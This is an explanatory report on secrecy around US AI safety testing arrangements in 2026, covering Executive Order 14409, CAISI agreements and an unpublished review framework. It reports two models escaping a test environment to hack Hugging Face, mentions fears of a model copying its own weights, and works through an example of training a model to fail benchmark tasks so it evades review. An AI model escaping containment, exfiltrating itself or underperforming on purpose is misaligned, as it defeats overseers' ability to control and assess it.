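# Secrecy in AI Safety Negotiations Between Governments and Developers

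## What is negotiated and which parts can be kept secret

In AI safety negotiations, governments and developers discuss the terms on which officials may examine a powerful AI model before the public can use it. These terms cover who tests the model, what the testers look for, who else may see it early and when the developer may release it. In the United States, such talks have led to a series of voluntary arrangements since 2023. The government published the full text of the first, announced others without releasing their text, and has declined to publish the framework for reviewing new models that the White House finished in August 2026.

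The talks concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The earliest arrangement, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Developers have long since released models more capable than those two.

### Why governments ask for access, and why they have to ask

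A model that can find software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and releasing it makes it available to both. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, compares such models with sensors and lasers, which also have civilian and military uses. Early access gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive applications while few people can use it. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) traces the renewed interest of spring 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials may also want information that has little to do with release dates. A letter of 14 May, published by Punchbowl News (2026), gives the examples of China stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and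 a model trying to copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

No federal statute requires a developer to hand over a model for testing. An executive order of October 2023 required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a new review but expressly barred reading it as a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

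Officials therefore have to bargain. According to the Congressional Research Service, a developer that takes part gets closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies, and in return may face probing questions about its model's architecture and training data. The terms can change substantially before signing. The White House postponed a signing ceremony for the June order over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30.

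The term "voluntary" also needs some care, because developers are negotiating with a government that has shown it can compel them. The same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Loesel prefers the existing voluntary tests to compulsory review because an administration that can block a company's revenue could extract concessions on unrelated matters, such as what a model may say about federal policy. That danger remains in a voluntary scheme if companies come to believe that refusing will hurt them.

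Four public bodies appear throughout these negotiations:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the developers' main point of contact for testing. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its latest name, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, follows the president's preferred term for AI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office.
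- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency. Under the June order its director determines which models fall under the review.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House and had a part in drawing up the new framework.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's testing body and has worked with CAISI on American models. Washington at one point asked developers not to give it new models before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

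### What happens in a pre-release review

In a pre-release review, the government gets access to a model and tests it before the developer offers it to others. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, describes CAISI's practice. The developer provides the model, often after reducing or removing its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, rather than how well it refuses. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work may happen in classified settings. The government then gives feedback, which the developer can use to improve the model. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

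Among other things, the two sides have to settle how closely they will work together during the tests. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* pointed out that continuous dialogue makes an assessment more thorough but takes more of both sides' time and resources.

The June order adds a further review stage for covered frontier models, its term for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The government may have such a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use it before general release. The review gives officials no formal power to forbid general release. The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

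### What Washington published of each arrangement

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The full text is public. The companies promised to let staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments, to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of significant new models. The reports would include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only so far as publishing them was responsible.

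Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

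These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it, perhaps for sound security reasons, would still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Although the 2023 commitments were entirely public, outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken one or had kept it without saying so.

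The next arrangement gave government testers access to the models themselves. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a press release of 29 August 2024, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. They did not require the companies to disclose safety issues to the public, and the Congressional Research Service observes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

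When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, CAISI said it had also renegotiated its two older partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI action plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the older partnerships "reflect updated MOUs".

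NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements of the agreements are each a few paragraphs long and give the parties, the purpose and some remarks by officials. Neither contains the text of a memorandum, so readers can learn that the terms with OpenAI and Anthropic changed, but not which clauses changed or what either side gave up. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August to ask why CAISI had, according to press reports, removed documentation about the testing agreements.

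By contrast, a later deal, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was made public. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Trump posted the two-page text online with the signatures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, like the previous month's framework, but its duties are general, which makes them easier to publish than a description of how an intelligence agency tests for hacking ability.

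### Five objects of secrecy

Outsiders can see different parts of different arrangements because officials can release some parts of an arrangement and withhold others. Five parts can be kept secret.

The first part that can be kept secret is the talks themselves: who attended, what each side asked for, and which drafts they rejected. When companies met officials at the White House on 4 August 2026 to discuss the new framework, only a handful of them were in the briefing room, according to a source cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). A government can hold talks in private and still publish the resulting rules, but the US government has not published its framework. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that only the participating technology companies would see the details, and five weeks later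 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the document still unpublished.

Thresholds and tests are a third object of negotiation. A threshold determines which models a rule covers, and a test measures whether a model has reached it. The classified benchmarking process under the June order contains both. The participants are another object, and they include everyone with a role in the arrangement as well as those who signed it. NIST named each company that agreed to testing. The administration has not named the trusted partners who receive new models early, and that list may well matter more than NIST's to a competitor or to a hospital hoping to be on it.

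The last object of negotiation is the information that the rules produce, meaning what a developer tells the government and what the testers find. Publication of this information has been uneven. NIST (2025) pointed readers to posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements that followed CAISI's tests. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd raised reports in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. However, CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. A policy on publishing results can evidently treat foreign and domestic models differently.

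### Four legal forms of secrecy

The reasons for withholding a document also differ in law, and the differences decide who can lift the secrecy.

*Classification* is the strictest form of secrecy. A government formally restricts information because its disclosure could damage national security, and only people with clearance may see it. A developer cannot release classified findings about its own model, even if it wants to.

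*Commercial confidentiality* protects information that a company keeps private and gives to a government in confidence. The 2023 commitments, for example, treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. This protection exists for the company's benefit, so the company can waive it. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in part when they wrote publicly about flaws that government testers had helped them fix.

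*Protection of internal deliberation* covers advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, such as the version of the June order with a 90-day review window. The usual justification is that officials speak more frankly when they do not expect publication. That justification is much weaker for the final decision, which people have to live under.

*Contractual non-disclosure* is a promise that binds the parties who made it, and they can release one another from it. Wang and colleagues mention that companies may lack the authority to disclose, on their own, information they have shared with governments or other companies. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements of the CAISI agreements whether the memoranda contain confidentiality clauses, so they do not know whether a developer is free to publish its memorandum.

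One test report can fall under all four forms of secrecy if it contains a classified finding, a detail of the model's design, an evaluator's provisional opinion and material covered by a non-disclosure clause. Removing the classified finding would leave the other three obstacles to disclosure.

An agency can also leave a document unpublished without using any of these forms. In the United States, the legal ground for withholding it matters when somebody requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless an exemption applies. This has already happened with the framework: ONCD declined to produce key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

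### A public rule with a secret threshold

Executive Order 14409 is public, so anyone can read that the government wants to review models with advanced cyber capabilities, how long it wants to review them, and which officials are responsible. But the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model is classified. Whether the rule is secret therefore depends on which part is meant, who it is kept from, and for how long.

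The order is public, the framework under it is unpublished, and the benchmark under the framework is classified. A reason for keeping the benchmark secret, such as that it would show attackers what American agencies can detect, does not automatically apply to the framework. Even if the framework were published, a developer might not know whether its next model is covered because, according to Nolan's source, the framework does not clearly define the terms "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk".

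The audience matters just as much. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a particular model qualifies, but the answer doesn't necessarily reveal the threshold. A company that submits several models and gets different answers can start to estimate the threshold, while a small laboratory that has never submitted one has no answers to work from. Legislators are another audience. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August, senators asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting advanced models in an unclassified reply, "with a classified annex if necessary", which could hold details that only readers with clearance may see.

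A negotiating position becomes much less sensitive once the parties have signed, although they may want to protect it for the next round. A report on a software flaw is dangerous until the flaw is repaired. Test questions need protection for as long as testers use them, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. It is harder to say how long the threshold should stay secret. New models may exceed it within months, but an adversary could still learn from it which abilities the NSA had considered dangerous and how well it could measure them.

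## The unpublished US framework of 2026

The US framework grew out of alarm at one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but kept it from general release because it judged the model's hacking ability too great a threat to cybersecurity. At the end of that month, ONCD held two meetings about the security risks of such models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan to put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI used by federal, state and local governments.

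The executive order that followed is broader, covering models that developers intend to release to anyone. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, intervened. Officials kept working on the text. A government list of withheld records includes a seven-page draft of the order dated 24 May, with discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

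*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the May draft of the order with the version Trump signed and identifies two notable changes, both in the part on frontier models. The signed version cut the review window to 30 days, although some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters had to consult. BGR had both versions of the order, but outsiders have neither the draft of the framework that companies marked up nor the final version, so they cannot trace what the companies asked for and what they got.

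### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the full text three days later as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review of frontier models. They were the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. The three had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, who would act through NIST.

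Clause (a) requires a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director and other defence officials. NIST is not among those consulted, although its testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements with developers to test unreleased models. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored. The definition is based only on cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

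Clause (b) orders officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", so the companies had a part in writing the rules from the start. The framework must let developers do three things, the first of which is to ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered.

Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order ties the period to the release to partners. It sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before general release, so a developer that followed every step and used the full window would wait more than 30 days before it could sell the model generally. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual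 property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework.

Finally, developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order suggests who might benefit, since it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Neither section sets selection criteria, provides a way to apply or requires anyone to name the partners.

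The bar on mandatory licensing in clause (c) limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies, so the Commerce Department could still use its export-control powers against a model, and it did so ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so neither a developer that disagreed with a designation nor a company that officials had rejected as a trusted partner could sue under the order.

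The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers and other observers expected to see the details. The White House later decided to keep them private.

### Interventions while the framework was in preparation

At about 1pm on Friday 12 June, the government telephoned Anthropic and told it to roll back the release of two models, Mythos 5 and its general-use version, Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no further details. The same source said that the company had already worked with the government on pre-release testing of Fable and had received explicit approval to deploy it. Anthropic asked what the threat was so that it could fix the problem, but officials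 held to their demand. At about 5:30pm, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the company cut off all its customers because it would have been difficult to cut off only foreign nationals. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials later worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

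The account of the telephone call comes only from Anthropic's side. If it is accurate, a developer that had completed testing and obtained approval lost the right to serve its customers within an afternoon. Outsiders cannot tell whether the approval carried conditions, or whether officials had learned something new since giving it. Anthropic's other dispute with the government makes the episode harder to interpret. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

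Two weeks later, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while the government was still building the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". On 26 June OpenAI launched the model as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. The administration gave its go-ahead on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 became generally available the next day.

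For about two weeks, OpenAI and the government followed something close to the process in clause (b), before the framework meant to govern it existed. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat and that the framework is voluntary in name only. Altman's evident reluctance gives this argument some support. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release on its own initiative. Google said on 21 July that it had also let the government see a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, early.

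During the same weeks, the public lost a source of information about testing when CAISI was told to stop publishing its reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that this instruction, which Senator Budd had asked about, was a pause while agencies carried out the June order.

The order also created a companion to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. Section 2 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, again on a voluntary basis. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those that participants find, and decide which repairs should go out first. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) treats the two schemes as a pair. They fit together because trusted partners who scan their systems with a covered model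 could find more flaws than software makers can repair at once. A list of those unrepaired flaws could help attackers. The terms on which companies take part are a different kind of document from such a list, and Protect Democracy, the nonprofit behind the FOIA lawsuit, has requested them as well as the framework.

### The briefing of 4 August

The finished framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July 2026 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". These details became public only at the end of October, when the government described the document to explain why it was withholding it.

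CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on Monday 3 August that the framework had met its deadline, but gave no details of its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

White House staff went through the text with industry representatives the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials did not let attendees scan or photograph it, and that five weeks later the companies were still relying largely on memory. This is an odd way to convey rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, whose effect can depend on a single word. Lawyers would normally want to read such terms several times before advising a company to hand over an unreleased model.

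People who were there disagreed about how finished the document was. The White House called it complete, and Nolan reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement. Forlini's sources described a review of the current draft. Forlini could not establish whether the framework was final, and reported that attendees had suggested another event.

### Who has seen the text and who has not

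The White House did not invite every developer, and reporters relied on unnamed sources to work out who attended. Their accounts mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini adds "a variety of smaller companies", but Nolan's source said that only a handful of firms were in the briefing room. Both may be right, because Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to several meetings that day, and officials may have shown different material at each.

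Companies that were not invited have had to rely on press reports. They include most developers of open-source models, according to Stan (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* also covers a coalition of groups from the left and right calling for the framework to be published. Many companies with less advanced systems may never need the framework, since their models are unlikely to qualify, but they may still compete with firms that take part or hope to become trusted partners themselves.

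Allied governments were outside the process too. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply. The answer matters in practice for Britain because its AI Security Institute tests American models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view.

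### What has leaked

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the briefing and based on several people who had been told about the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source (the developer keeps the model's weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.

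This differs from the order, which covers a model if its cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and national security risks could include far more than hacking. The framework may add conditions of its own, or the definition may be only a rough guide to when a developer should contact the government, with the NSA still applying the benchmark. Speaking to Axios in September, one source summarised the government's message to developers about new frontier models as "you know what I mean", which suggests the definition is a rough guide.

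The exclusion of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is the best-supported of the leaked terms. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it for POLITICO in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios adds that the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Their treatment before release is less clear, and according to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights do not know whether they may submit an open model voluntarily.

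The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. Officials told the companies that they were considering adding them, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the conservative Daily Signal. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing. The timing does not show whether Nvidia had any influence. If the successive drafts were public, anyone could check whether the exclusion predated Huang's visit.

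The framework also does little to address the Chinese open models that worry US officials, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said American firms take part to seek the US government's goodwill, which the Chinese developers have no reason to do. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for those models and that the government was still separately negotiating restrictions on their use.

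Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the product people will use, but it leaves less time to fix any problems testers find, particularly if the developer has already announced a launch date. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, so a developer may have no single office to deal with.

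During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access to it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", in the words of Axios. Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan takes the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, which would make it a significant concession by the companies. Developers use their unreleased models internally, and outsiders have few ways to oversee that use. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell cites. But the phrase could equally refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model. The two readings imply very different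 rules, and the public cannot check which is correct because the framework is unpublished.

The Hugging Face breach also drew attention to a gap in the framework. Axios learned in September that the final version contains no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. This leaves open whether companies must tell the government about such incidents privately. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent law. Sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to start the process with the government or who would review their models.

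These accounts deserve some caution because the sources are anonymous, several work in an industry with a stake in the outcome, and they could not take copies away. Reporters at several outlets, using their own sources, agree that open models are exempt, and Nolan's source independently confirmed that the key terms lack clear definitions. Only Axios has reported the restriction on employees.

### What officials have said about the secrecy

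The White House has never published a full explanation of its decision. The closest it came in August was the anonymous official's remark to Axios that some information may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official asserted a right to withhold the text but gave no reason for doing so. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the plan not to publish.

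Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy, national security and the evolving nature of the document, but does not attribute them to a named official. Some people who attended the briefing similarly explained the vague guidance they had received by saying that the framework would change as the technology developed. The prospect of revisions does not explain why companies outside the process should be unable to read the current version, when developers may have to decide within weeks whether to submit a model.

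On national security, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. The leaks partly support this distinction. The exemption for open models and the advice to submit models late are administrative, and an adversary would gain little from learning them. Details of how the government stores submitted models are more sensitive because they could help someone steal one.

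### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

Eight weeks after the private briefing, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the day it was signed. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft had attended the August briefing but did not sign.

The commitment's internal controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. Oversight staff should have enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start".

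Publication let outsiders assess the text almost at once. By 13 October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, had described it as a positive step in many ways that left other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. On the same day, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explained it to readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Analysts of the August framework, meanwhile, were still trying to establish which models it covered.

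The contrast is limited evidence about secrecy, because such general promises are easier to publish than rules for handling unreleased models. Still, the administration plainly did not object in general to publishing voluntary agreements with AI companies, and the companies were willing to sign a public one.

### The position in late 2026

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced Protect Democracy's lawsuit at the start of September. Within two weeks, the lawsuit produced 132 pages of records, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government answered a narrower request for the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms and the legal authority for both schemes. It had found 30 records,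 totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

Bot Mutiny reports that the exemptions the government claimed for the framework include the one for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with what happened in August, when a White House official implied that the text was unclassified and staff showed it to company representatives. Part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the briefing. As of 6 November 2026, the framework remained unpublished, and the public account of its terms still came from the leaks of August and September.

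## The national security argument for secrecy

In October, the government refused to release the framework, telling Protect Democracy that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", according to the refusal letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The level of danger is unclear because this wording matches none of the three levels in Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret.

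Officials have not publicly explained how the damage would come about, so anyone who wants to assess the claim has to reconstruct the argument. It needs four premises:

1. The withheld material would help an adversary, such as a hostile government or a criminal group, to do harm.
2. The adversary could not easily get it some other way.
3. The harm would outweigh the value of publication.
4. Nothing narrower than full secrecy, such as removing a page or waiting six months, would prevent the harm.

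If only the last premise fails, officials may still withhold part of a document, but they have no security reason to withhold all of it. They also need to make the argument separately for each thing they want to keep secret.

### Tests and thresholds

The national security argument for secrecy is strongest for test items. Testers cannot try everything a model might do, so they give it a sample of tasks and use the score to infer its general ability in an area such as hacking. That inference fails once a developer knows the tasks, because training on the answers raises the score without making the model any better at hacking. This can also happen by accident, when published test questions end up in training data.

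Under the US framework, developers have more reason to want a low score, because a high one brings a review and may delay the release. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model counts as covered if it solves at least 60. A developer whose model can solve 70 could train it to fail 15 of those. The model would then score 55 and avoid review, though it would still be almost as capable of breaking into real systems.

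A foreign intelligence service would have a different use for the tasks, because it could learn from them which attack techniques the NSA knows about. It would struggle to reconstruct the tasks from outside. The public would gain little from seeing the exact tasks, since people could judge the benchmark fairly well from a description of the skills it covers and how testers score them. All four premises therefore hold for tasks still in use, but not for such a description. US bank supervisors gave a similar reason for hiding the models behind their stress tests.

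A capability threshold is also sensitive because it can reveal which attacks the government fears. Suppose the NSA designated any model that could break into a fully updated company network without human help. An adversary who knew the threshold would learn that the agency feared this kind of attack, perhaps because it doubted that defenders could stop it, and that it worried less about weaker abilities. The adversary could then test its own models against the same threshold.

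Some information about the threshold will come out anyway. If officials treat one model as covered and let another go straight to general release, the threshold probably lies somewhere between the two. A foreign government can buy access to both models once they are on sale and run its own tests. Its estimate would be rough, because it would not know how the NSA weighs different skills, but the estimate would improve with every release. The exact scores may deserve protection for a time, but a general statement of the kind of ability that triggers a review would reveal much less and help developers plan.

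### Trusted partners

A published list of trusted partners would show attackers whose systems to target. An attacker who broke into a partner's systems might be able to use the model before everyone else had time to prepare, or steal the partner's own list of unrepaired flaws.

How much attackers would learn from a list of partners with early access depends on the partner. They already target large banks and cloud companies, and could guess that some of them have early access. They would be less likely to guess the name of a rural hospital, which probably also has weaker defences. Officials could withhold the names of such partners and still publish the selection criteria, the number of partners and their sectors.

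The danger also fades once a model goes on general sale, because early access then gives an intruder no special advantage. The government has withheld 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners of AI companies. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6. If that record concerns GPT-5.6, its names had been out of date as a guide to early access for more than three months when the government refused to release them. Bot Mutiny reports another justification for withholding the records, which is that the names come from confidential customer lists. That concern is mainly commercial and may last longer than the security one.

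### Talks and test results

The security argument is weakest for the talks. An adversary would gain little from learning that a company had asked for a shorter review, unless the discussion also mentioned a specific weakness in a model or an agency's defences. Officials could redact those passages. Any general case for closed talks has to rest on the claim that negotiators speak more frankly in private.

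The argument for secrecy applies to some test results more than others. A report on a software flaw plainly meets premises one to three until the program's maker fixes the flaw, after which testers could publish a summary. The argument hardly applies to results for a model whose weights anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, because an adversary can run its own tests. CAISI published its assessment of that model.

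### What the 30-day period gives away

The dispute centres on the rules, and their best-known term is the access period. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, already gives the length of that period, so an adversary would learn nothing from reading the same number in the framework. The order also lists the responsible officials and the subjects of the access rules, so an adversary would learn nothing from seeing those in the framework either.

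Officials could still add sensitive details about those 30 days to the framework. A government-held copy of an unreleased model is worth stealing, and a thief would want to know which building holds it, how the network is arranged and who has the passwords. Officials could put such details in a separate annex, and nobody has reported that the seven pages contain them. The storage terms that leaked to Axios are more general and would tell a competent thief nothing unexpected.

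The leaks also weaken the second premise. Publication would still give adversaries official confirmation of reports that rest on anonymous sources, but it is hard to see what harm a foreign government could do with confirmation that open models are exempt.

A better reason agencies sometimes hide rules is that people who know them can evade them. Tax authorities, for instance, do not publish everything that triggers an audit. But a Chinese laboratory has no need to evade a voluntary American framework that does not apply to it. American developers have the most to gain from evasion, and the largest of them have already seen the text.

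### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, proposed a way to sort such cases in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and named the four possible combinations. The last column of the table applies them to an AI review.

| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name | Example from an AI review |
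|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | How to report an incident |
| High | Low | Military | Test tasks still in use |
| High | High | Information sharing | Unrepaired software flaws |
| Low | Low | Public domain | Length of the access period |

Open-source programmers publish their code because other people find and fix the mistakes in it, while an army hides its gun positions because a map would help the enemy far more than its own side. When disclosure would help both defenders and attackers a great deal, it makes sense to tell the people who can fix the problem and few others, which is roughly the purpose of the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. When disclosure would help neither much, there is no security reason for secrecy, and the decision can be based on other values such as accountability.

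Most of the framework's reported terms belong in the table's first or last row. Defenders would have some use for these terms. For example, a small laboratory outside the process could copy the storage and logging standards, and a hospital could learn whether to expect early access to a model.

Swire also explained that hiding a defence works better when the defence is effective against a first attack, attackers get few attempts, they learn little from each one, they cannot easily share what they learn, and defenders can change the defence between attacks. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but it will not catch many more if survivors can warn their friends. Software seldom meets these conditions because attackers can probe it thousands of times.

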